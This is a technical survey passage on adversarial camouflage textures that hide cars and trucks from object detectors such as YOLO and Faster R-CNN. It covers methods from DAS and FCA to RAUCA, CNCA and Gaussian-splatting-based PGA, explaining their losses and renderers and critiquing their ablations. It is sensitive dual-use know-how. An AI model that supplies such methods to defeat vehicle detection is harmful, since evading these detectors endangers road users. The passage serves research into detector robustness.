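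The table separates the two differences between DAS and FCA fairly well. Against YOLOv5, extending DAS to the whole body lowered detection by 12 points, and switching to FCA lowered it by another 28. The second step was also larger for the other three detectors. Coverage explains only part of FCA's advantage, and the rest comes from attacking the detector's outputs directly, pasting instead of adding, and dropping the seed image.

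DAS is a weak attack on object detectors, sometimes weaker than random patterns. In tests by Li and colleagues, YOLOv3 kept an AP of 0.803 under DAS, compared with 0.672 under noise. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) also found that DAS did worse than random textures on some detectors. DAS mainly targeted image classifiers and worked better against them, reducing the accuracy of ResNet-152 from 73.51% to 32.49%.

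### Making the detector see a person

*Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021; published at IJCAI 2022) introduces Coated Adversarial Camouflage (CAC), an attack on the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN. CAC aims for a particular wrong label, mostly "person", whereas any detection failure counts as success for FCA. In Faster R-CNN, a region proposal network suggests areas that may contain an object, and a classifier then labels each area.

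Several proposals usually cover the same car, with slightly different positions and sizes. If the texture fools the classifier on only one of them, another can still produce a "car" box. CAC therefore keeps the top *n* proposals after the detector has removed near-duplicates, and attacks all of them at once:

$$\min_{T}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J\big(f(x,p_i),\,y^{*}\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the rendered picture, *p<sub>i</sub>* is a proposal, *f* gives its class probabilities, *y*\* is the label the attacker wants, and *J* is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of that label's probability. If three proposals have "person" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the proposal with the lowest probability contributes about three quarters of the total and dominates the next update. Duan and colleagues call this dense-proposals attack a kind of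 data augmentation, since each proposal is a differently cropped picture of the car. Detection fell steadily as they raised *n* from 50 to 300, and they used 300.

CAC needs no driving pictures for training. It renders a jeep on plain-color backgrounds, at any rotation and a range of distances, and varies the brightness, camera noise and the strength of each color channel to imitate printing errors. The team tested each texture on 400 pictures of a city scene they built in the Unity game engine. The surrogate found the ordinary jeep every time (a score of 1.00), and scored 0.97 with simple army camouflage, 0.91 with a random mosaic and 0.06 with CAC. Because training used no city streets, this is a stronger test than pasting the car into pictures from the training set.

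The evidence for the "person" label is thinner, because the score only measures whether the detector found a car or truck. The team relies on example pictures to show the wrong label. They argue that "person" is a more dangerous error than a random one such as "cake", but this is not obvious for a following vehicle, which should brake for a person at least as readily as for a car.

Side views were harder to attack, especially on some unseen detectors. Attention maps showed that the network focused on the wheels, which the camouflage leaves unpainted.

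### Training with twenty backgrounds

FCA needs thousands of pictures that contain the car, along with the camera position for each, whereas the Flexible Physical-camouflage Attack (FPA) by Li and colleagues needs only empty backgrounds. Because FPA's renderer places the car in the background, the program can identify the car's pixels directly and compute the true bounding box from the car's outline.

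FPA uses PyTorch3D and a UV map. Its rendering varies the viewpoint, light type, light intensity and paint reflectivity for each image, so the texture has to work on both dull and shiny cars. Its loss resembles FCA's, combining the highest box overlap and the highest confidence among the predictions with a smoothness term. Another term penalizes colors that a printer can't reproduce, and an optional one pulls the texture toward the average background color.

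A diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in steps, produces the texture. Gradient descent changes the model's weights rather than the pixels directly. The resulting 480 × 480 image has clearer shapes than the speckle that pixel-by-pixel optimization tends to produce.

The version optimized against YOLOv5 on the full CARLA set lowered that detector's AP@0.5 from 0.979 to 0.088. A version that used only 20 CARLA backgrounds, none containing a car, lowered it to 0.104. This suggests that variety in viewpoint and lighting, which the renderer supplies, matters much more than variety in scenery.

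The comparison with FCA is less clear-cut than in the headline results. When both methods optimize against YOLOv3, FPA leaves it with an AP of 0.212 and FCA with 0.265. Li and colleagues credit the diffusion model with a large gain because their direct-pixel version left YOLOv5 at 0.493. But that is a poor score for a texture against its own surrogate, and FCA's direct-pixel method does much better against its own, so the baseline may have been badly tuned. The attack loss alone gave 0.226, while adding both the smoothness and printing penalties gave 0.088. Penalties normally restrict an attack, so differences between runs may account for part of this gain.

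The background-color term helps the car blend into its surroundings, as ordinary camouflage does, but modestly weakens the attack. With the term, the share of pictures in which YOLOv5 missed the car fell from 91.08% to 83.56% in desert scenes and from 92.59% to 87.27% on grass.

### Conflicts between distances and angles

All these methods sum gradients from many views. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with this.

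One problem is that gradients become sparse as the car gets farther from the camera. If a door covers 40,000 image pixels at 5 meters, it covers about 4,400 at 15 meters. The renderer then samples only scattered points of the door's texture, and the texture pixels between them get no gradient. Optimizing from that distance changes only isolated dots, and a camera slightly nearer or farther away samples different ones. Nearest gradient calibration corrects this by giving each unsampled texture pixel the gradient of the closest sampled one within a set radius. A moderate radius worked best. Too large a radius spreads gradients onto unrelated parts of the car.

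The other is the disagreement between angles in the fender example. Similar views also cause trouble, because their gradients point the same way and the update counts them several times over. The second correction, loss-prioritized gradient decorrelation, sorts the views in a batch by loss, with the view that is still hardest to fool at the front. It keeps that view's gradient whole. From each later gradient it subtracts whatever lies along the gradients before it, a procedure known as Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization:

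$$g_i^{\perp}=g_i-\sum_{j<i}\frac{g_i\cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\lVert g_j^{\perp}\rVert^{2}}\,g_j^{\perp}$$

The update is the average of the resulting gradients. If the fender example had a second texture pixel that only the front camera sees, with a gradient of 0.10, the side view's gradient would be (0.15, 0) and the front view's would be (−0.12, 0.10). Plain averaging gives (0.015, 0.05). If the side view has the higher loss, the front view's gradient becomes (0, 0.10), and the average is (0.075, 0.05).

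The side view now improves five times as fast, but the front view gets slightly worse, whereas plain averaging would have improved it. The method therefore prioritizes the worse view more than it reconciles the two. This is a reasonable choice for an attacker, because plain averaging can leave directions from which the attack is weak.

Liang, Liang and colleagues optimized textures against YOLOv3 on 20,000 CARLA images, applied them to the simulated car and tested them from all directions. They then removed each correction in turn.

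| AP@0.5 (%) | No correction | Distance only | Angle only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 11.75 | 3.45 | 8.63 | 2.16 |
| Faster R-CNN (unseen) | 40.95 | 18.33 | 31.63 | 14.57 |

The distance correction accounts for most of the improvement on both detectors. The angle correction contributes less, although it helps more as the number of views per batch rises from 1 to 40. The distance correction adds 18.0% to the time of each step, and the angle correction adds 4.6%.

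The uncorrected version already does far better than older textures such as FCA, which scored 52.56% in the same test. Most of the gap between FCA and the full method must therefore come from something other than the correction, perhaps the larger training set or a sharper texture. The final texture was weakest against ground-level cameras. The detector's AP was 12.53% with the camera level with the car, about 2.5% at an elevation of 5°, and zero from 15° upward. The team attributes this to the tires, which are clearly visible from low angles.

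### What a pasted car lacks

The mesh renderer by Kato and colleagues uses an even ambient light and one directional light. Each triangle's brightness depends only on its angle to the directional light, so trees and buildings cast no shadow on the car, and its paint reflects nothing around it. The CARLA background may show sunset, fog or wet asphalt, but these don't affect how the pasted car looks. Li and colleagues improve the lighting model, but their program picks light settings at random instead of matching them to the background, so a brightly lit car can appear on a dim street.

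*DTA* (2022), an attack built on a learned renderer, lists shadows and reflections among the factors that change how a texture looks in the final image. These effects also change the gradients. Suppose the optimized pattern relies on contrast between two patches with brightness 0.8 and 0.2. If a tree's shadow cuts the light to 30%, the camera records 0.24 and 0.06, and the contrast falls from 0.6 to 0.18. A renderer without shadows never produces that image, so the optimization cannot account for it.

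*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that how well a renderer reproduces real scenes largely sets the upper limit on an attack's performance. FCA's results are consistent with this. Its texture cut YOLOv3's AP by 0.63 in pictures with the car pasted in, but by 0.38 when Liang, Liang and colleagues painted it on the car inside CARLA, although their test also used lower camera angles.

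## Learned renderers that reproduce light, weather and surface detail

A game engine can render shadows and reflections, but it supplies no gradients for optimizing a camouflage pattern. *DTA* (Differentiable Transformation Attack), presented at CVPR 2022, trains a neural network to predict how the engine would draw a car in different paint. Gradients pass through the network, so the attack can optimize a pattern under the engine's lighting.

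DTA's network starts from an image of the car that the rendering engine has already drawn, so it only has to recolor the paint. This is easier than imitating a renderer, which the CAMOU team had judged too hard.

### Recoloring the engine's picture

For each place and camera angle, CARLA renders the car in one flat color. The program cuts the car out of this picture to make a reference image, which a convolutional network turns into four feature maps, each with a red, green and blue value for every pixel. To recolor the car, the program takes the new texture's color at each pixel, subtracts the value in one map, adds the value in a second, multiplies the result by the value in a third and adds the value in the fourth.

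The texture never enters the network, so the network cannot memorize particular patterns. Suryanto's team, which built both DTA and its successor ACTIVE, later found that the multiplication and the final addition were enough. That leaves a short formula for image pixel *p*:

$$I_p = a_p\,\eta_p + b_p$$

Here η<sub>p</sub> is the texture color that lands on the pixel, *a<sub>p</sub>* is the share of that color that reaches the camera, and *b<sub>p</sub>* is everything that does not depend on the paint, such as reflections, windows and tires. In the earlier example of a tree's shadow, *a* is 0.3 and *b* is close to zero. Where the sun glints off the hood, *a* might be 0.05 and *b* 0.9, so patches with brightness 0.8 and 0.2 come out nearly identical, at 0.94 and 0.91.

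The gradient of an image pixel with respect to the texture is *a<sub>p</sub>*, which is close to zero under glare. Pixels in glare therefore barely affect the texture update, and the optimization concentrates on views where the pattern is visible. Because the formula treats every pixel separately, it can't reproduce colored light reflected from a bright door onto the panel next to it.

The team trained the network on images of a simulated Toyota Camry at 75 places in one CARLA town, viewed from eight directions at a distance of 5 meters. The engine drew the car in 50 random flat colors at each position, and the network learned to turn an image of the car in one color into an image of it in another. With flat colors, the program did not need to know where a pattern would fall on the body. On new places and new colors, the best network had a mean squared error of 0.00068, or a typical error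 of about 2.6% of the brightness range. That average probably includes the blacked-out background, which is easy to predict, so the error on the car itself is likely somewhat larger.

DTA runs the engine only before optimization begins, to collect one set of reference images at 250 places, and then computes thousands of updates without it. CAMOU had to render the car again for every candidate pattern.

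DTA places the pattern much more crudely. It tiles a 16 × 16 mosaic across a flat sheet, shifts, scales and tilts the sheet to match the camera's position so that it lines up with most of the car's flat surface, then trims it to the car's outline. This treats the car as one flat surface, although a hood and a door in the same picture face quite different ways. The team acknowledges that the projection is inaccurate for complex shapes, and adds random shifts and rotations during optimization so that the pattern does not depend on exact placement. The final simulator test uses Unreal Engine's own method of repeating the tile, so the car looks slightly different there than it did during optimization.

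### Projecting a tile from three sides

ACTIVE, which the same team presented at ICCV 2023, replaces the tilted sheet with triplanar mapping, a technique from game graphics. It needs only a depth image, which records the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel, and no UV map.

From that distance and the camera's position, the program computes the 3D position of each pixel's surface point. Neighboring points give two directions along the surface, and their cross product is the surface normal, the direction the surface faces. The program picks whichever of three fixed axes is closest to the normal, then colors the point as if a projector on that axis were casting the repeated tile onto the car.

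Suppose the tile is half a meter wide and has 64 × 64 texture pixels, the resolution ACTIVE uses. A point on a door is at *x* = 2.30, *y* = 1.10 and *z* = 0.75 meters, with *z* pointing up, and its normal is (0.10, 0.97, 0.20). The normal's *y* component is the largest, so the program ignores *y* and looks up the tile by *x* and *z*. Along *x*, 2.30 meters is four whole tiles plus 0.30 meters, and along *z*, 0.75 meters is one tile plus 0.25 meters. The point is 60% of the way across the tile and 50% of the way up, at column 38, row 32. A point on the hood faces upward, so the program would use *x* and *y* instead.

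The gradient follows the same lookup in reverse. Because the tile repeats, each texture pixel receives gradients from many places on the car body.

Triplanar mapping still distorts the pattern on sloping surfaces. The pattern stretches by a factor of 1.41 where the surface lies at 45 degrees to the projector, and by a maximum of 1.73 where the surface is angled equally to all three axes. The pattern also jumps wherever the program switches from one axis to another, such as along the curve between a fender and the hood. Unreal Engine's world-aligned textures work in much the same way, so these flaws appear in both the optimization and the test.

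Because the tile doesn't depend on one model's UV map, the program can optimize it on several cars together. Suryanto's team used five, from a small Citroën to a large Nissan Patrol, and averaged the loss over vehicles and views. They kept five other cars for testing.

Training a renderer on several cars would have been slow with DTA's recipe, so the team also cut the training colors to nine: black, white, gray and the six pure primary and secondary colors. Using nine colors instead of 50 reduced the training set from 281,250 images to 50,625 and the training time on their machine from 20.4 hours to 3.7. The network's SSIM, a similarity score on which 1 means identical pictures, fell only from 0.986 to 0.985. Nine colors suffice because, if the output is a straight-line function of the paint color, as in the short formula above, the extreme colors determine everything in between.

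Similarity scores do not show whether a texture exploits the renderer's remaining errors. A more direct test compares the detector's score on the learned renderer's images with its score on the engine's images of the finished texture. For DTA, YOLOv3's AP@0.5 rose from 16.91% to 41.95%, so the attack lost much of its effect in the engine. For ACTIVE, it rose from 1.28% to 7.29%. For FCA, which used the plain mesh renderer, it rose from 52.05% to 92.28%. Suryanto's team saw that reflections on the metallic paint covered most of FCA's pattern.

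### The stealth loss

DTA's attack loss takes the detector's highest "car" confidence, *C*, and minimizes −ln(1 − *C*). A texture can satisfy this loss by making the detector call the car a truck. ACTIVE's stealth loss tries to remove the detection altogether:

$$L_{atk}=-\ln\Big(1-\max_{i,\,c}\;p_i(c)\,o_i\Big)$$

where *o<sub>i</sub>* is the objectness of predicted box *i* and *p<sub>i</sub>*(*c*) is its score for class *c*. The maximum runs over every class, and over every box whose IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5.

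If the best box has a class score of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.8, the product is 0.72 and the loss is −ln(1 − 0.72), or about 1.27. If the texture lowers the objectness to 0.2, the product falls to 0.18 and the loss to about 0.20. The slope of the loss is 1/(1 − product), which is about 3.6 at 0.72 and 1.2 at 0.18, so confident detections influence the update most.

If the texture makes the detector label the car a truck, with a class score of 0.9 for truck, 0.1 for car and an objectness of 0.8, DTA's loss would be about 0.08, leaving little for the optimization to reduce. The stealth loss would still be 1.27, because the program uses the high score regardless of its label.

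A box that covers only the front half of the car might have an IoU of 0.45, and the cutoff would then make the loss ignore it, however high its confidence score.

Two more loss terms make the pattern less conspicuous. The smoothness loss penalizes the difference *d* between neighboring texture pixels by −ln(1 − |*d*|), so a difference of 0.1 adds 0.11 to the loss and a difference of 0.9 adds 2.3. The camouflage loss uses K-means clustering to find the dominant colors in the background pictures, then penalizes each texture pixel for its distance from the nearest of them. The team adapted it from the older penalty for unprintable colors, replacing the printable colors with those background colors. Finally, random output augmentation changes the brightness, contrast and scale of each rendered picture before the detector processes it.

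The team tested each of these parts. In this table, the "inherited" column is the pipeline taken from DTA, and the ordinary car has an AP@0.5 of 93.01%.

| YOLOv3 AP@0.5 (%) | Inherited | With triplanar mapping | With random output changes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTA's loss | 60.48 | 48.21 | 48.43 | 24.66 |
| Stealth loss | 60.13 | 43.70 | 38.85 | 22.48 |
| Stealth and smoothness | 58.90 | 43.36 | 36.00 | 20.21 |
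| Stealth and camouflage | 56.17 | 42.04 | 38.66 | 24.34 |
| All three | 57.81 | 50.87 | 40.70 | 28.22 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from better placement and random output changes, which together cut the score by about 36 points even with DTA's old loss. The stealth loss cuts it by only two more. However, the table shows average precision for the "car" class, which counts a car labeled "truck" and a car with no box at all both as misses, so it does not capture the change that the stealth loss was designed to make.

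With both of the loss terms that make the texture look natural, smoothness and camouflage, the attack is weaker than with DTA's loss in the same pipeline (28.22% against 24.66%, where lower is stronger). The camouflage loss is responsible, since the smoothness loss alone strengthens the attack. For the photographs of a printed scale model, the team picked the texture with the strongest attack, which may not be the one that best matched its surroundings.

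### Lighting and weather on a UV map

Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (*RAUCA*, ICML 2024) object to repeated tiles because a tile lands differently on the car during optimization than it does afterward. A UV map avoids this by tying every texture pixel to one point on the body. But the older UV-based attacks were limited by the mesh renderer they used, by Kato and colleagues, which has a single artificial light.

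RAUCA combines the two approaches. The mesh renderer draws the car with its UV texture, which determines the shape, the viewing angle and the placement of the pattern. A second network, called the environment feature extractor, takes a cutout image of the same car, painted white, at the same spot in CARLA. It outputs the two maps from the short formula, and the mesh renderer's image is multiplied by one and added to the other. Fog fits this formula. With *a* at 0.4 and *b* at 0.5, patches of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.82 and 0.58, two pale grays that differ much less than the original patches.

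A car far from the camera fills only a small part of a training picture, so errors on it hardly affect the average loss. The team therefore multiplies each picture's loss by the ratio of total pixels to car pixels. A car that fills 2% of the frame gets a weight of 50, and one that fills 25% gets a weight of 4. This lowered the mean error on the car from 7.22 to 6.50 at 5 meters and from 6.76 to 5.23 at 20 meters, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

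The other change is the weather. The team rendered the car under 16 combinations of four sun angles and four fog densities. For each combination, they used 128 viewpoints at each of 20 places, for a total of 40,960 pictures. They then optimized textures with and without each part.

| YOLOv3 AP@0.5 | Mesh renderer alone | With the environment network |
|---|---|---|
| One weather setting | 0.60 | 0.42 |
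| 16 weather settings | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The extra weather conditions help only when the renderer can reproduce their effects on the car. With the plain mesh renderer, they make the attack slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the evenly lit car then stands out unrealistically from dark or foggy backgrounds, which steers the optimization in the wrong direction.

RAUCA's attack loss resembles ACTIVE's stealth loss, but it multiplies the score by the IoU instead of applying a cutoff, and it considers only the "car" class. A box with a class score of 0.9, an objectness of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.8 scores 0.576, for a loss of 0.86. The choice of loss matters far less than the renderer. When RAUCA was tested with different losses, YOLOv3's AP was 0.304 with its own loss, 0.331 with FCA's and 0.348 with ACTIVE's.

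### Texture pixels that never changed

The mesh renderer by Kato and colleagues stores a small block of color values for each triangle. Its code fills those blocks from the UV map but doesn't pass gradients back, so earlier attacks optimized the blocks and then converted them into a printable UV map, with some stretching. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) wrote the missing backward pass in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, an extension of RAUCA, but found that much of the optimized map was still random noise.

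This happened because the renderer went through the triangles' color values and, for each, blended the four nearest pixels of the UV map. Where the map was finer than the blocks, many of its pixels were never among the nearest four, so they got no gradient and kept their random starting colors. The team reversed the loop to go through every pixel of the UV map and spread its color over the eight nearest values in the triangle's block, so every pixel gets a gradient. Liang and colleagues correct a different gap, which appears as the car moves away from the camera.

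The extension also adds ACTIVE's random output changes and a revised weather set. The table shows the average AP@0.5 over six detectors when one part of the final method is removed or replaced. A lower AP means a stronger attack.

| Version | Average AP@0.5 |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.082 |
| No gradients to the UV map | 0.091 |
| No random output changes | 0.095 |
| No smoothness term | 0.160 |
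| Original 16-weather pictures | 0.17 |
| No environment network or gradients to the UV map | 0.201 |
| One weather setting | 0.233 |

Optimizing the UV map directly brings the smallest gain of any part tested, despite the attention it gets in the paper. The environment network brings a much larger gain. Direct optimization does allow constraints such as smoothness on the printed pattern itself, whereas before they could be applied only to rendered pictures.

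Removing the smoothness penalty nearly doubles the detector's score, so the penalty strengthens the attack, although a penalty would normally be expected to restrict it. The attack stays strong for penalty weights from 0.001 to 10. These results make FPA's unexpected gain from its smoothness and printing penalties look less like a fluke. Suryanto's team plausibly suggests that a camera is unlikely to capture abrupt differences between neighboring texture pixels, so a pattern that relies on them loses its effect.

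The gain from the revised weather pictures is harder to interpret. In CARLA every sun angle below the horizon looks equally dark, and two of RAUCA's original four angles were below it. The revised set has one below and three above. It also uses random camera positions and changes the car's surface from glossy paint to something closer to a matte sticker. All three changes were made together and the test pictures share them, so part of the improvement from 0.17 to 0.082 may come from training under the test conditions. The comparison between one weather setting and the original 16 is cleaner, and it shows the score falling from 0.233 to 0.17.

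### A truck in Unreal Engine 5

*Truck Adversarial Camouflage Optimization* (TACO; Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2024) applies similar ideas to an M923 military truck, using the newer Unreal Engine 5 and optimizing the texture against YOLOv8. It also has two stages. A differentiable renderer draws the textured truck without realistic light, and a network then turns that drawing into a realistic image. To guide the lighting, the network also takes a depth image and a picture of the same truck in plain gray in the same scene.

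Unlike the networks in DTA and RAUCA, TACO's network processes the texture itself. It can therefore represent effects that multiplication and addition cannot, but it might fail on patterns unlike those it was trained on. TACO trained and tested the network on 4,000 textures, including 2,000 of random noise and 300 from Van Gogh paintings. The network reached an SSIM of 0.9989 on textures it had not trained on. This score is not comparable with ACTIVE's 0.985 because TACO's renderer pastes the truck into the engine's own picture before the comparison, so the background, wheels and bumper match automatically.

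YOLOv8 has no objectness score, so TACO's loss uses the class scores. It sums −ln(1 − score) over all 80 classes and every box that lies mostly on the truck. To find these boxes, TACO divides the overlap by the area of the predicted box rather than by the combined area, as IoU does. Suppose the truck fills 300 × 150 pixels and the detector draws a box of 100 × 100 pixels around the cab. The IoU is only 0.22, so ACTIVE's cutoff would ignore the box. TACO's measure gives 1.0, so its loss suppresses the box too. A second term penalizes boxes that closely match the truck's position.

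With the full loss function, YOLOv8's AP@0.5 was 0.0099, compared with 0.7295 for the truck's original color. The class term alone lowered it to 0.0283, so the other terms made little practical difference on the surrogate, although they helped more on unseen detectors. YOLOv8 also sometimes detected nonexistent objects beside the truck, which suggests that the pattern affects detection beyond the area it covers.

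The team's description of the optimization casts doubt on these scores. They divided the truck's positions into 17 for training and 8 for testing, with 1,000 pictures per position, but then describe running the optimization on "the 8000 unseen samples", which matches the size of the test set. If the phrase is literal, the near-zero score comes from the same pictures used to optimize the texture. The team also tested nothing outside the simulator.

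### Patterns from a text prompt

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, who also wrote RAUCA, worked on the camouflage's appearance in *CNCA* (Customizable and Natural Camouflage Attack, NeurIPS 2024). *CNCA* generates the UV texture with Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model. A user can ask for "colorful graffiti" or "snake texture", and the method adjusts the result to fool the detector.

The generator converts the prompt into text features, lists of numbers that steer the drawing. CNCA adds another list, the adversarial feature, without changing the prompt or the generator's weights, whereas FPA changed the weights. The generator draws a texture in 20 steps, a renderer of RAUCA's type puts it on the car, and YOLOv3 scores the picture. The gradient passes back through the detector, the renderer and the generator to the adversarial feature, so each update takes a lot of computation.

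CNCA clips each number in the adversarial feature to the range from −τ to τ, because the texture would stop matching the prompt if the feature grew without limit. It also rearranges the UV map so that neighboring car panels lie next to each other in the flat image. This lets a design such as graffiti continue from the door to the fender and stay recognizable.

The attack's strength varied somewhat with the prompt. YOLOv3's AP@0.5 was 0.712 for the ordinary car, 0.479 for "yellow black graffiti" and 0.561 for zebra stripes. Prompts for natural objects tended to produce slightly less effective textures than abstract ones.

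In a survey, 45 people rated pictures of the cars from 1 (not natural at all) to 5 (very natural). CNCA's car averaged 2.84, compared with 1.84 to 2.11 for DAS, FCA, DTA and ACTIVE, and 4.68 for the ordinary car. CNCA's car looked the most natural of the adversarial designs, but most people would still notice it. DAS had done well in its own survey, so these ratings seem to depend a great deal on how researchers ask the question.

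The team then varied the limit τ for a single prompt and asked people to judge how natural the texture images looked and how well they matched the prompt.

| Limit τ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 AP@0.5 | 0.606 | 0.449 | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.520 |
| Naturalness score | 4.79 | 3.54 | 3.33 | 1.46 | 1.71 |

Lyu and colleagues report that a looser limit gives a stronger attack but a less natural picture. That holds between 0.1 and 0.5. Beyond 0.5, the attack gets weaker and the pictures mostly get worse too. A looser limit allows every texture that a tighter one does, so the weaker attacks must come from the optimization failing to find good textures. The best setting also varies by prompt, and the user has to find it by hand.

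*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) edits a photograph so that the vehicle's paint matches its surroundings or something else in the scene. Because it has no 3D model of the vehicle, it cannot separate the paint's own color from the light falling on it, and nothing in the method makes the pattern work from another angle.

### One tile for any car, or one map for each

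With a world-aligned tile, an attacker can cover a sedan or a van in printed copies of the same square without a 3D model of the vehicle. But every texture pixel has to work wherever it lands, including the hood, doors and trunk. ACTIVE covers the whole car with repeats of one 64 × 64 pixel tile, which has 12,288 color values.

A UV map gives each panel its own pattern. A map of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels has three million color values, and the optimization can use some of them for the view where the detector is hardest to fool. But the map doesn't fit a car with a different layout, and even one car model can have two layouts, like the Audi e-tron that Phute and colleagues used.

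RAUCA's extension reduces the training needed to add a vehicle. Its environment network has to learn each new shape, so the extension pretrains it on three cars, a simple boat and a few basic solids. After pretraining, the network converged in 5 passes through the data for an Audi A2, compared with 26 from scratch, and in 24 passes for a plane, compared with 132. Each vehicle still needs its own 3D model and texture optimization. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* reports that a pattern optimized for an SUV remained effective on a sports car and a minibus.

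Placement clearly matters when it is badly wrong, as ACTIVE showed by gaining 7 to 16 points, depending on the loss, from triplanar mapping alone. The added benefit of a UV map is less certain, because no study changes only the mapping, but RAUCA's results hint that it is small. With one weather setting, RAUCA's UV texture left YOLOv3 with an AP of 0.42, compared with 0.439 for ACTIVE's tile in the same study. RAUCA gained a clear lead only after adding the 16 weather settings, which a world-aligned method could also use.

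A UV map's precision also depends on how accurately the wrap is applied. DTA and ACTIVE randomly shift and rescale the tile during optimization, so their patterns should tolerate some careless fitting. RAUCA applies its random changes to the rendered image, so the texture stays in exactly the same place on the car. A vinyl panel fitted three centimeters too far back could therefore weaken a UV design more than a tiled one, but none of the three papers measures this.

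## Textures optimized in reconstructed real scenes

The learned renderers in DTA, ACTIVE and RAUCA imitate CARLA, so even a perfect imitation would keep CARLA's differences from the real world. Its cars only approximate the curves, paint and glass of real ones, and its streets are simulated too. Some recent work therefore builds a 3D model from photographs of a particular car where it stands, then optimizes the texture inside that model. The attacker also doesn't have to find a mesh of the car or build one by hand.

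### Adv3D and neural radiance fields

The first attempts used neural radiance fields, or NeRFs. A NeRF is a neural network that represents an object or scene by returning a color and a density for any given point in space. The program draws each pixel through differentiable steps, evaluating the network at many points along the line of sight and adding up the colors, with less weight on points behind dense material.

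*Adv3D* (Li, Lian and Chen, 2023) used a NeRF car to attack 3D detectors, which estimate each object's position, size and heading as well as its class. The car came from Lift3D, a generator that builds NeRF objects from synthetic pictures, rather than from a real vehicle. *Adv3D* pasted it at random positions into real photographs from nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with six cameras. The attack kept the car's shape fixed and optimized its texture to lower the detector's confidence in every object in the picture, so the car was meant to hide the other objects too.

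When Li and colleagues pasted in a car with the adversarial texture, the mean average precision of one detector, BEVDet, fell from 0.307 to 0.132. The same car with its ordinary texture lowered it to 0.234, so about 40% of the drop came from adding a car that blocks the view of others and that the dataset's labels don't include. Li and colleagues also name lighting as a limitation, because the lighting on the pasted car doesn't match the surrounding photograph.

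### How 3D Gaussian splatting works

3D Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a large collection of soft, colored blobs. It starts from ordinary photographs taken from many positions. A standard program matches points between the photographs to work out where each camera stood, which also gives a rough cloud of 3D points. Each point becomes a blob with a center *μ*, a shape *Σ* that sets its size, stretch and rotation, an opacity and a color. The blob fades with distance from its center:

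$$g(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\Big)$$

To draw a picture, the program projects ("splats") every blob onto the image as a soft ellipse and blends the ellipses from front to back. The color of image pixel *p* is

$$I_p=\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the color of the *i*-th blob from the front and *α<sub>i</sub>* is its opacity at that pixel. If a red blob with opacity 0.6 lies in front of a blue one with opacity 0.8, the pixel is 60% red and 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% blue, and the remaining 8% comes from whatever is behind them. The program compares its pictures with the photographs and adjusts the blobs until they match. It can then draw the scene from positions where no camera stood.

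The blending weights also scale the gradients passed back to the blobs' colors. In the example, the detector's gradient at that pixel is multiplied by 0.6 for the red blob and 0.32 for the blue one. Each blob's color therefore serves the same role as a texture pixel on a mesh.

### PGA: one pattern for every viewpoint

*3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced PGA, the first car camouflage attack built on this technique. PGA needs 200 to 300 pictures, which can come from a video. The team captured 282 frames of a full-size Volkswagen Golf Sportsvan by flying a drone around it. PGA reconstructs the car and its surroundings together, and a segmentation network finds the area to repaint. The optimization lowers the detector's confidence in the car by changing only the colors of the blobs, not their positions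 or shapes. The last step converts the recolored blobs into a textured mesh for printing.

A reconstruction can match the photographs and still place some blobs beneath the car's surface, where they show through from one direction but not from another. PGA pulls the blobs onto the surface by adding terms taken from an earlier method, SuGaR, to the reconstruction.

The other problem is that a blob can have a different color from each direction. Splatting allows this so that it can reproduce highlights. The color seen from direction *d* is, in effect,

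$$c(d)=c_0+h(d)$$

where *c*<sub>0</sub> is constant and *h* varies with direction. Suppose that more red on a door lowers the detector's confidence from the left, and more green lowers it from the right. An optimizer free to change *h* makes the blob red from the left and green from the right, which no ink can do. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) deliberately exploits this freedom to hide patterns that appear only from certain viewpoints in a splatted scene. PGA changes *c*<sub>0</sub> alone, so every change to the pattern looks the same from all sides.

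PGA takes the viewpoints one at a time instead of averaging over them. As soon as the detector misses the car from one viewpoint, the program moves to the next, so easy views don't use up changes that harder ones need. Before each update it also adds faint noise *σ* to the background to help the detector find the car. The result is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{c_0}\;\max_{\lVert\sigma\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;L\big(I(c_0)+\sigma\,(1-m)\big)$$

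Here *I* is the rendered image, *m* marks the car, and *ε* limits the noise. The idea is that a pattern that still works against an unhelpful background should also work on a different street.

The noise is probably too weak to do that. In the supplement by Lou and colleagues, the noise limit *ε* is 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Cutting *ε* to a tenth of that value raised the AP@0.5 of Faster R-CNN, the surrogate, only from 2.53% to 2.98%. In the main paper, the average AP over four detectors was 22.87% with both the consistency measures and the noise, and 27.32% or 30.50% with only one of them. Some of the noise's apparent benefit may be variation between runs.

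The team compared PGA with older textures on 1,440 CARLA images per method, at distances of 5 to 20 meters in sunny and cloudy weather. In the main comparison, the pattern covers only part of the body, which is cheaper to apply. The team repeated the test with full coverage in the supplement. The table averages the scores over both weather conditions, four distances and four detectors.

| Average AP@0.5 (%) | Part of the body | Whole body |
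|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| FCA | 62.0 | 43.7 |
| DTA | 60.3 | 30.1 |
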